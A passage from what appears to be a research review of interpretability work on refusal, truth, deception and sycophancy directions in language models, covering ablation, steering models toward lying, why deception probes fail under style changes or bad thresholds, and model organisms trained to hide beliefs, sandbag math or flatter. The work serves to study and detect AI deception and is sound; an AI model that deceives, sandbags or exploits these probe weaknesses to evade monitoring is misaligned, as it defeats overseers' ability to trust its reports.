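| Case | Average projections | What zeroing does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | harmful 8, harmless 0 | Makes harmful prompts resemble harmless ones |
| Truth, centered on zero | true 3, false −3 | Puts every statement halfway between true and false |
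| Truth, off center | true 9, false 3 | Puts every statement beyond the false average |

Zeroing erases the difference between the groups in all three cases, but the results differ. In the first case, a harmful prompt ends up where harmless prompts normally are, so the model answers it. In the second, the statement ends up on the boundary, so the model has to rely on something else to classify it. In the third, the model would be expected to call every statement false.

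The perfect switching rates would fit the third case. They would also fit the second case if the models default to "No" when this information is missing. The search may even have favored directions of the third kind, because it selected for "No" answers and zeroing those directions reliably produces them.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make the general version of this argument. They point out that typical activations are often far from zero and that the usual level of most behaviors is not "none", so zero is a poor stand-in for the absence of a behavior. Their method, affine concept editing, first moves the projection to a known reference point and then adds a chosen amount of the behavior:

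x' = x − r̂(r̂·x) + r̂(r̂·μ) + αr

Here μ is the average activation without the behavior, and r is the average activation with it minus μ. The first two terms are ordinary ablation. With α = 0, every activation gets the average projection of examples without the behavior, and with α = 1, it gets the average projection of examples with it.

Ordinary ablation is therefore the same as this method with

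α = −(r̂·μ) / |r|

If we treat "true" as the behavior, this gives α = 0.5 (3/6) for the centered truth direction, so the operation removes half of the behavior. For the refusal direction in the table, α = 0, so the operation removes all of the behavior. For the off-center truth direction, α = −0.5 (−3/6), so the operation removes more than all of it.

Marshall and colleagues tested affine editing on refusal in ten models. In Llama 3 8B, it made refusal depend much less on the prompt than adding a vector did. Zero can be a bad reference point even for refusal, and the choice mattered most in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ordinary ablation made that model produce gibberish, while affine editing gave coherent text.

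They did not test truth, where the choice of reference point is less obvious. Setting every statement's value along the direction to the average for false statements would make a model reject true statements, and using the average for true statements would make it accept false ones. The midpoint between the two averages favors neither answer. But if the direction represents what the model believes, none of these choices makes the model dishonest, because a model that has come to believe Paris is not in France is honest when it says so.

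### Reading a direction well and changing answers with it

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ablated a different truth direction in Gemma 9B, the general truth direction from Bürger and colleagues, and changed far fewer answers. Like Long and colleagues, they told the model to label factual statements incorrectly. At layer 20, the direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but ablating it there changed only 18.1% of the model's answers.

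Tiwari and colleagues' result is compatible with the near-perfect switching rates Yu and colleagues found in the same model, because their methods differed. Yu and colleagues optimized their directions to switch answers, ablated them at every layer, and told the model to answer accurately. Tiwari and colleagues used a direction designed to classify statements and ablated it at one layer, so later layers could have rebuilt the information.

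To find out which parts of the direction matter, Tiwari and colleagues broke the activations down into sparse autoencoder features. The probe's score is approximately a sum over features:

score ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

where fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is its direction and w is the probe's direction. A feature can line up closely with the probe and still contribute little because it is rarely active. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5.

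They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by a gradient-based estimate of each feature's influence on the answer. The top 100 features on the two lists had only 12 in common. They then ablated sets of 16 features chosen in different ways:

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activity combined | 17.6% | 39.9% |
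| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Estimated influence only | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features that aligned best with the probe moved its score three times as much as removing the features high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. The random features are a weak control, because most features are inactive on any given input and removing an inactive feature does nothing. A better check is how much each removal changed the activation. Removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the features high on both lists, so greater disruption to the model does not explain why removing the features high on both lists changed more answers.

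The first row qualifies the paper's title. When features were chosen by their activity as well as their probe weights, a set of 16 had almost the same effect as the whole direction. The probe therefore did contain information about what drives the answer, and the mistake was to look only at its weights.

Ablation also failed to make the lying model honest. In a test on 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710, regardless of whether they were true. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The raw counts overstate the imbalance because the model originally gave few "False" answers, but as a share of each original answer, changes from "True" were still nearly three times as common. Removing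 these features mostly pushed answers toward "False", which is also the simplest explanation of the truth cone results.

Ablating more features didn't always change more answers either. Ablating 96 shared features changed 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

### Removing a false name

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, recovered some correct answers by removing something much narrower than truth. They studied Minerva-7B, a chat model trained on Italian and English text. Minerva usually corrected a falsehood when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth. But when the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", Minerva accepted the error on 18 of 25 facts, compared with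 1 to 4 under other wordings.

Davide and Collovà read the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how strongly an activation favors each word in the vocabulary and so gives every word its own direction at each layer. In 25 wrong answers, the correct name was still among the ten most favored words somewhere in layers 19 to 29 of 32. For each of these prompts, they ablated one direction across those layers and had the model answer again:

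| Direction ablated | Answers changed, out of 25 | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The false name | 22 | 11 |
| The true name | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 7 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 | 0 |
| A probe for false premises | 3 | 0 |

The random direction makes this result much more convincing because it shows that disturbing the activations is not enough to restore correct answers. The direction for the true name is an even better control because ablating it changed many answers and corrected none. However, removing the direction for the false name also made 3 of the 25 answers worse.

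Davide and Collovà also see the last row as evidence that a direction can be readable without controlling the answer. That is true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The probe classified premises with 77% accuracy at layer 10 but only about 61% in the layers where they ablated its direction. More importantly, if the direction represents "this premise is false", removing it from a model that has already accepted the premise shouldn't produce a correction. A better test would be to ablate the direction on prompts where the model corrects the error and see whether it stops doing so.

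They did run such a test with the names. On 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, only 17 answers still contained the truth after the true name's direction was ablated, compared with 113 after a random direction was ablated. But the model didn't always replace the truth with a lie. In one answer, it attributed the Mona Lisa to "an Italian artist named Italian painter". Removing refusal lets a model answer as it would any other question, but removing the true name doesn't give it the plausible alternative it needs to lie convincingly.

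### Pushing a model toward lying

No published experiment seems to have ablated an honesty direction in a model giving honest, free-form answers. A few researchers have instead added a deception direction, which tests whether that direction is sufficient to cause deception, but not whether an honesty direction is necessary for honest answers.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) steered Qwen2.5-1.5B with a direction taken from the difference between lying and honest runs. None of the eight steered answers contained the correct word, but they weren't lies. Asked a question whose answer was Mercury, the model said "Harmony", and at moderate strengths it said it wasn't sure. Steering therefore scored eight out of eight when any answer without the correct word counted as a lie, but zero when Nyoma required a specific, plausible false answer. Subtracting the direction from lying runs didn't restore the truth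 in any of the eight cases either. The experiment covers one small model and very few facts, but it shows that a loose definition of lying can easily make damage to a model look like control over whether it lies.

An example in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) has a similar problem. When steered toward dishonesty and asked about a missing cookie, the model blamed "a secret society of ninja cookies". The answer is false, but nobody would believe it, and the model made up a much more plausible excuse without steering.

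*Can LLMs Lie?* reports better control in Llama-3.1-8B, using PCA on 200 pairs of prompts and steering at layers 10 to 15. When told to lie, the model still answered honestly 20% of the time. Steering toward honesty raised this to 60%, and steering toward lying lowered it to 0%. Because the model was already lying in most cases, the second result shows that steering can make a model lie more consistently when told to, which is easier than making an honest model lie.

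Steering the model toward lying at half strength also had little effect on ordinary questions, lowering its MMLU accuracy from 61.3% to 57.1%. Accuracy should have fallen much further if the direction had made the model lie whenever it knew an answer. Stronger steering might have made it do so, but the paper gives no MMLU score for lying at full strength.

The paper's clearest parallel with refusal comes from removing lying instead of honesty. The researchers picked questions that the model almost always answered correctly when asked plainly and almost always got wrong when told to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads lowered the rate of lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. The researchers chose the heads for this effect, so some success was likely, but switching them off also reduced lying in longer answers. When told to make up answers about Jeff Bezos, the unedited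 model called him a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads switched off it said he founded Amazon. Lying on instruction may therefore resemble refusal more than honesty does, since lying and refusal can both depend on a small part of the model, and removing that part leaves the model answering normally.

However, a model's honesty can probably be changed through more than one direction. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) steered individual features up or down and found 112 that switched a model between revealing a secret key and hiding it. It kept only the features that worked, so the count doesn't show how reliably each one works. A model can also hide a key without lying about it, so these features may not control lying.

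Luikham's experiments on Llama 3.1 70B come closest to ordinary lying because the prompts gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to. Adding a deception direction could raise fabrication far above its normal level, which none of six random directions did. Subtracting one was less predictable. The table gives a judge's average deception score, where the unsteered model scored 6.2 for fabrication and 49.7 for omission:

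| Source of the direction | Fabrication, −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Omission, −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, end of prompt | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 14.2 |
| Instructed lies, response | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 61.1 |
| Unprompted lies, end of prompt | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 | 25.8 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| Unprompted lies, response | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 37.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

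Steering weakly away from deception helped in every case, but at higher strengths most of the directions had the opposite effect. Subtracting the last direction at strength 1 more than tripled the fabrication score, raising it well above the 4.1 to 10.5 that random directions produced. The judge still rated the text 99 out of 100 for coherence, so garbled text can't explain the increase. It may explain part of the highest omission score, where coherence fell to 56. If the direction measured how deceptive the model was, subtracting more of it should not have increased fabrication.

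## Do deception probes detect the same thing across different lies?

A direction can detect deception without controlling it, so probes might generalize better than steering does. In an early study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained probes on a model's activations while it was under instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to Luikham, they then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceived without being told to. Their best reported AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B was 0.999.

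### A detection rate of 96% or 73%

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks responses, but using a probe also requires choosing the score at which it flags a response as deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set this threshold on ordinary chat answers, aiming to flag 1% of them, and reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. On a set of role-playing scenarios, correcting the mistake lowered the detection rate from 96% to 73.2%.

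The probe scores each token and averages the scores over the answer, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of harmless answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless answers and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of tokens exceed, which gives long answers more weight. Suppose 98 harmless answers have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring 1, and two have 10 tokens each, all scoring 5. More than 99% of the tokens score 1, so pooling puts the threshold at 1 and both short answers are false alarms, a rate of 2% instead of 1%. A threshold that is too low catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

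The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept*, lowering the allowed false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% cut the falsification probe's detection rate from 56.8% to 18.9%.

### Pirates, poets and the choice of layer

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar trained probes on four Gemma 3 models that had been told to lie about facts. On new examples in plain prose, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight other styles, including pirate, poet, child and robot. The average AUROC across these styles fell to 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for the 4-billion, 0.609 for the 12-billion and 0.485 for the 27-billion. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which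 removes the cues the probes had learned.

Adding training examples in four of the styles seemed to solve the problem. On the other four, the new probes averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. But for the largest model, Kumar read layer 27 in the first experiment and layer 34 in the second:

| Style absent from training | Layer 27, plain examples | Layer 34, plain examples | Layer 34, four styles added |
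|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Nearly 90% of the improvement came with the change of layer. The choice of layer seems to matter much more than the narrow training data, at least in the largest model, although Kumar concludes that narrow data entirely explain why larger models did worse. The plain examples gave little basis for choosing a layer, since the best one on those examples ranged from 9 to 61, out of 62.

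Al Zami and colleagues describe a similar case in Llama 3.3 70B, where the model lies by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question. A probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies at layer 20. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked them well, but it caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Researchers who tested only layer 20 might have concluded that the model represents this kind of lie differently.

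### How many dimensions does the signal need?

Kumar also argues that deception can't be a single direction. He trained probes on only the top few PCA components of the activations. Across the four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 with one component and from 0.91 to 0.99 with five, and it was at least 0.977 with ten.

These figures don't show how many directions represent deception. Write u₁ to u_k for the components and w₁ to w_k for the probe's weights on them. The score is

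w₁(u₁·x) + … + w_k(u_k·x) + b = (w₁u₁ + … + w_k u_k)·x + b

The expression in brackets on the right is one vector, so a linear probe on ten components still reads a single direction. Kumar found that this direction differs from the one along which activations vary most, which may well reflect topic or wording. A better test for a second direction is to remove the first and train a new probe, as Ying and colleagues did with truth.

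Kumar also ran PCA on the differences between honest and deceptive activations and found no statistically significant component. The test compared the real differences with data made by flipping the signs of randomly chosen differences. But PCA depends on the products ddᵀ, where d is a difference, and flipping the sign of d doesn't change ddᵀ. If PCA first subtracts the average difference, as it usually does, it removes from the real data the shift that a deception direction would produce. The test could therefore hardly have found a consistent direction even if there was one.

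The tests across datasets are more informative. The table gives the AUROC of probes trained on one dataset and tested on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed factual lies | Role-play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| Instructed factual lies | MASK | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed factual lies | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.854 | 0.222 |
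| MASK | Instructed factual lies | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

Kumar interprets these failures as evidence that the model represents different kinds of deception in separate regions. That would explain scores near 0.5, which we would expect from a direction unrelated to the lies in the test. It explains the score of 0.147 less well, because reversing that probe would give 0.853. The probe seems to detect something, perhaps obedience or answer length, that goes with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

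Kumar says that mismatched layers don't explain the failures, because retraining the probes at the best layer for the test dataset didn't help. For the largest model, he reports that the average score fell from 0.602 to 0.574. But 0.602 is supposed to be the average of the scores in the last column, and those scores actually average 0.418, so this check needs to be repeated.

### When a false statement is not a lie

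Some failures may come from test cases that aren't lies. In Kumar's factual dataset, 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive may not be deceptive, because the model gave the right answer despite its instructions.

The problem is harder with models that researchers have trained to deceive, known as model organisms. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to say that a van has never crashed. If the model still believes that the van crashed, it is lying. But training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence whenever someone asks about the van, without any belief about the crash. A probe that finds no lie in the last two cases is right, but the benchmark counts it as wrong.

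Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. In several cases, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Even without special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviors in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

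Labels are also doubtful in some tests that use ordinary models. One part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies from four open-weight models, uses the same harm-pressure setup as Wang and colleagues' test of Claude. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the labels on Llama's responses. Its labels differed for 34% of the responses labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest, though the checker could also have been wrong. It found far fewer mismatches in the Claude version.

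There is no complete solution, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can build tests only from lies they already have some way to detect, and those may be easier to catch than the lies that matter most.

### Thirteen models with a checked belief

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. Some believe the user is a woman and others that the user is a man, but all of these deny knowing the user's gender. Other organisms deliberately fail math questions in English, invent citations, or flatter people who seem to work at Anthropic. For each behavior, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it, collected responses, had another model lightly edit them, and then fine-tuned the organism on the edited responses without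 the prompt.

They kept a test response only if the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Since the training data included such reasoning, an organism might have learned to write it by rote. So they also tried tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it, such as translating a sentence into French, where word endings can depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of these cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. An earlier organism from Liars' Bench, trained to believe that the user is male, did so in 49%. Even a perfect organism would score below 100%, because some of the tasks allow a neutral answer.

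The researchers compared four detectors. The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill's method. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The unrelated-questions classifier uses the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions unrelated to the conversation. The fourth detector is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the tested model's reasoning and answer.

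The table gives median results for the first three. The prompted lies are wrong answers to trivia questions, which models gave under 64 different system prompts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
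|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance. Its threshold came from ordinary chat answers and evidently didn't suit these conversations. For example, a detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks them. The Apollo probe's activations therefore still contained some useful information about these lies.

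The model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. This trend may not hold for trained lies, since all 13 organisms come from two closely related models of the same size.

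### Detectors that read the conversation

Detectors that use the whole network also generalize poorly to new kinds of lie, so probes may not fail only because they read one direction at one layer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. Training on half the kinds of lie raised the AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other kinds, the AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning.

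The limits of linear probes therefore can't fully explain the poor transfer. The detectors did transfer between similar-looking settings. Training on cases where a model denied that it could handle ASCII text helped with cases where it played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

Prompting alone worked much better in a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about the transcripts. Many of the lies are apparent from the conversation, so this result doesn't show that the model can inspect its own intentions. Models also did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves.

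Hopkins and colleagues doubt some of their labels. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with the correct answers available. In one setting, a model picks the wrong answer because a star marks it, then gives a plausible reason that doesn't mention the star. The researchers count this as a lie but concede that the model may have no access to the real cause of its choice. In role-play settings, the persona may have changed what the model believes.

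The censored Qwen3 models avoid some of these problems, since nobody built them as tests. Casademunt and colleagues asked each model to judge its own answers as if another model had written them, and it did almost as well as an uncensored model. A linear probe did worse than the model's own judgments on Qwen3-32B and about as well on Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe learned only from pairs of instructions on unrelated subjects, so something in the contrast between the paired instructions carries over to censorship. However, the researchers chose among ten pairs partly by how well the probes did on a few censored questions.

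### Several kinds of deception, or one that probes miss

A probe may fail on a new kind of lie because the model represents that kind separately. The model may instead represent both kinds in the same way, while the probe relies on some other feature of its training data. Or the new cases may not be lies. We can't distinguish between these explanations in most of these experiments, because they change the kind of lie, the wording and the reliability of the labels at the same time.

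The best evidence for a shared representation comes from training probes on several kinds of lie and testing them on one left out. Al Zami and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B. Excluding denials of hazardous knowledge, the probes had an average AUROC of about 0.92. A direction found by contrasting honest and deceptive characters did equally well, without any labeled lies. Both results suggest that many kinds of lie have something in common that probes trained on narrow data miss. Von Klinski and colleagues improved a probe by removing confounds, which also suggests this.

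But more variety doesn't always help. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining more kinds of lie did not improve generalization. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a wider range of instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one of the two Qwen models underlying their model organisms and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the other.

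Cooney and colleagues also ran the clearest test of whether trained lies are hard to detect because the model isn't actually lying. They gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt used to create the gender organisms. The prompt told the model the user's gender, and the model denied knowing it. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50, so neither fine-tuning nor a missing belief can explain its failure on this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning causes its poor performance on the trained organisms. Fine-tuning might have changed how the model represents lying, or it might have left the model not knowing the user's gender in some of the cases where it denies knowing it.

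Detectors that catch instructed lies can also miss unprompted ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but flagged only 9% of unprompted lies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. If they were also less clearly deceptive, the result is weak evidence that models represent unprompted lying differently from instructed lying.

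The strongest evidence for more than one representation comes from denials of knowledge. The Apollo probe failed on them in the gender test, and similar probes did badly on the denials of hazardous knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues tried to fix this by adding characters who falsely claim ignorance, along with honest ones. The direction from these characters flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not it was true.

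They had more success with a direction that had nothing to do with lying. They compared 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, such as private details about real places, and added the same scripted denial after each one. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. The two sets of questions differed in topic and form, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. But if it represents whether the model knows the answer, a detector could catch these lies by combining that information with the words of the denial, even if the model doesn't represent the lie itself.

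## Does sycophancy steering behave more like refusal or like honesty?

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user against its own judgment. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and a model that normally answers 6 says 5 as well. Readers can see the agreement in the text, just as they can see a refusal. But the reply is dishonest only if the model believes the answer is 6, and readers can't tell from the text whether it does.

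The word "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. When people rated chatbot replies for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), their ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that excessive praise is mostly for what the user has produced, so a model can be sycophantic without changing its position on anything.

### Two vectors from the same recipe

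*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced CAA and used it to build vectors for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. The sycophancy examples were multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion and one of the two answers matches it. Most of these questions have no correct answer, so the vector represents the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with the user, whatever the model believes.

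The table gives the effect of subtracting each vector (−1) or adding it (+1). The multiple-choice scores are the average probability of the sycophantic or refusing answer, and the open-ended scores are GPT-4's ratings from 0 to 10:

| Test | Sycophancy, −1 | 0 | +1 | Refusal, −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 2 13B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
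| Open-ended, Llama 2 7B | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The refusal vector worked as intended on multiple choice but had no effect on open-ended answers. This probably reflects the steering method more than refusal itself, since *SteeringSafety* also found that CAA barely suppressed refusals that ablation removed. The sycophancy vector worked on open-ended answers, though the starting score was very low. On multiple choice, both adding and subtracting it made the sycophantic answer less likely.

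Sycophancy steering had a small effect on TruthfulQA. In the 13B model, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the probability to 0.57. But subtracting it also lowered the probability of the correct answer on MMLU, from 0.63 to 0.58. If subtraction only made the model more willing to state its own view, it should not do worse on MMLU, where no user offers an opinion. A general tendency to disagree could explain the TruthfulQA gain, because the wrong answers there are popular beliefs.

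Newer models show a similar pattern. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, built vectors from the same kind of question for three open models and tested them on 20 open-ended prompts, such as a request to praise a bad wedding toast. Adding the vector raised the sycophancy score given by a judge from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3. Subtracting it lowered the score by 5 to 11 points. At the layers with the strongest response, steering in either direction tended to lower sycophancy.

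### A user who insists on a wrong answer

Suppose a model correctly says that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, but gives in when the user insists otherwise. A steering vector might fix this by making the model less likely to agree with anyone, or by restoring the answer it gives without pressure.

Write a for a vector's push toward agreeing with the user and h for its push toward the model's own answer. The total push toward agreement is

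a + h when the user's claim matches the model's own answer

a − h when the user's claim contradicts it

| Vector | a | h | User insists on *Stegosaurus* | User insists on humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers agreement | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Restores the model's answer | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A test where the user is always mistaken can't distinguish these vectors, but measuring the change in agreement when the user is right can. If agreement with correct users falls, the vector is at least partly lowering agreement in general. If the model already agrees with every correct user, the second vector can't increase agreement, but it shouldn't reduce it.

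As in other honesty tests, researchers should compare replies with the model's neutral answer rather than with the facts. They should also count replies that give no answer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, sorted replies to pushback by whether the model held its answer, flipped to a wrong one, or abandoned its answer without choosing another. After a correct first answer, Llama-3.2-1B flipped in 43.1% of cases and abandoned its answer in 8.2%. A vector that turned every flip into an abandoned answer would reduce the flip rate to zero without restoring any correct answers.

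### Testing both sides of a claim

Buchan (2026) ran a version of this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. For each topic, two users took opposite sides. When prompted to act as a friend in a casual conversation, the model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, so at least one of those answers can't be its real view.

Buchan then steered with a difference-in-means vector that pointed from agreeing replies to disagreeing ones. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14% to 20%, depending on which items are included. The vector therefore lowered agreement in general, though more on topics where the model had agreed with both sides.

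This is unsurprising for a vector built from agreement and disagreement. The experiment also couldn't show whether steering restores a true answer, because the unsteered model almost never accepted false factual claims. The topics on which it was sycophantic were nearly all matters of taste, and it may have had no firm views on them to counteract the steering.

Steering a model toward generic skepticism can reduce sycophancy nearly as well as using a targeted vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models toward critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge. These role vectors achieved 68% of the sycophancy reduction of CAA, the targeted method, on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The skeptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 facts, but that test is too small to rule out a general tendency to disagree.

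### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for three behaviors. Sycophantic agreement repeats a user's false claim, genuine agreement repeats a true one, and sycophantic praise flatters the user whether or not the claim is true. Their questions covered arithmetic and simple facts, and they kept only those that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

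Difference-in-means gave almost the same direction for the two kinds of agreement in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

They then steered along each direction. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the targeted behavior and then for whichever other behavior changed more:

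| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviors have distinct representations that researchers can steer independently. The evidence for praise is good. The two kinds of agreement might instead be combinations of an agreement direction A and a truth direction T, because sycophantic agreement in these data is always false and genuine agreement is always true:

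sycophantic agreement = A − T

genuine agreement = A + T

If A and T are at right angles, the cosine similarity of these combinations is

(|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

This is close to 1 when T is short and reaches 0 when T is as long as A. A representation of truth that grows stronger with depth in the model could therefore by itself explain the observed fall from 0.99 to 0.07.

The steering results also fit. Adding A − T gives a = +1 and h = −1 in the notation above, since the models knew the answers. The push toward agreement is then 2 when the user is wrong and 0 when the user is right. Subtracting A + T gives 0 when the user is wrong and −2 when the user is right. Each intervention would change only one kind of agreement, even if neither kind had its own direction.

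If this explanation is correct, subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector should make a model stop agreeing with users' false claims without making it contradict their true ones. The main experiments mostly added sycophancy instead, because the filter meant that the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim. The researchers also tried harder questions based on TruthfulQA, where Qwen3-30B agreed with 49.8% of users' false claims. On these questions, steering with the vector changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as genuine agreement.

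### Holding an answer under pushback

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tried to make models keep correct answers when challenged. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They steered the residual stream, the MLPs or selected attention heads using directions from linear probes. Steering the heads worked best.

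The table gives percentages of all questions. The two middle columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and flip rates, assuming that both come from the same runs:

| Model | Right at first | Right and held | Wrong, then corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unsteered | 52.4 | 31.1 | 11.5 | 42.6 |
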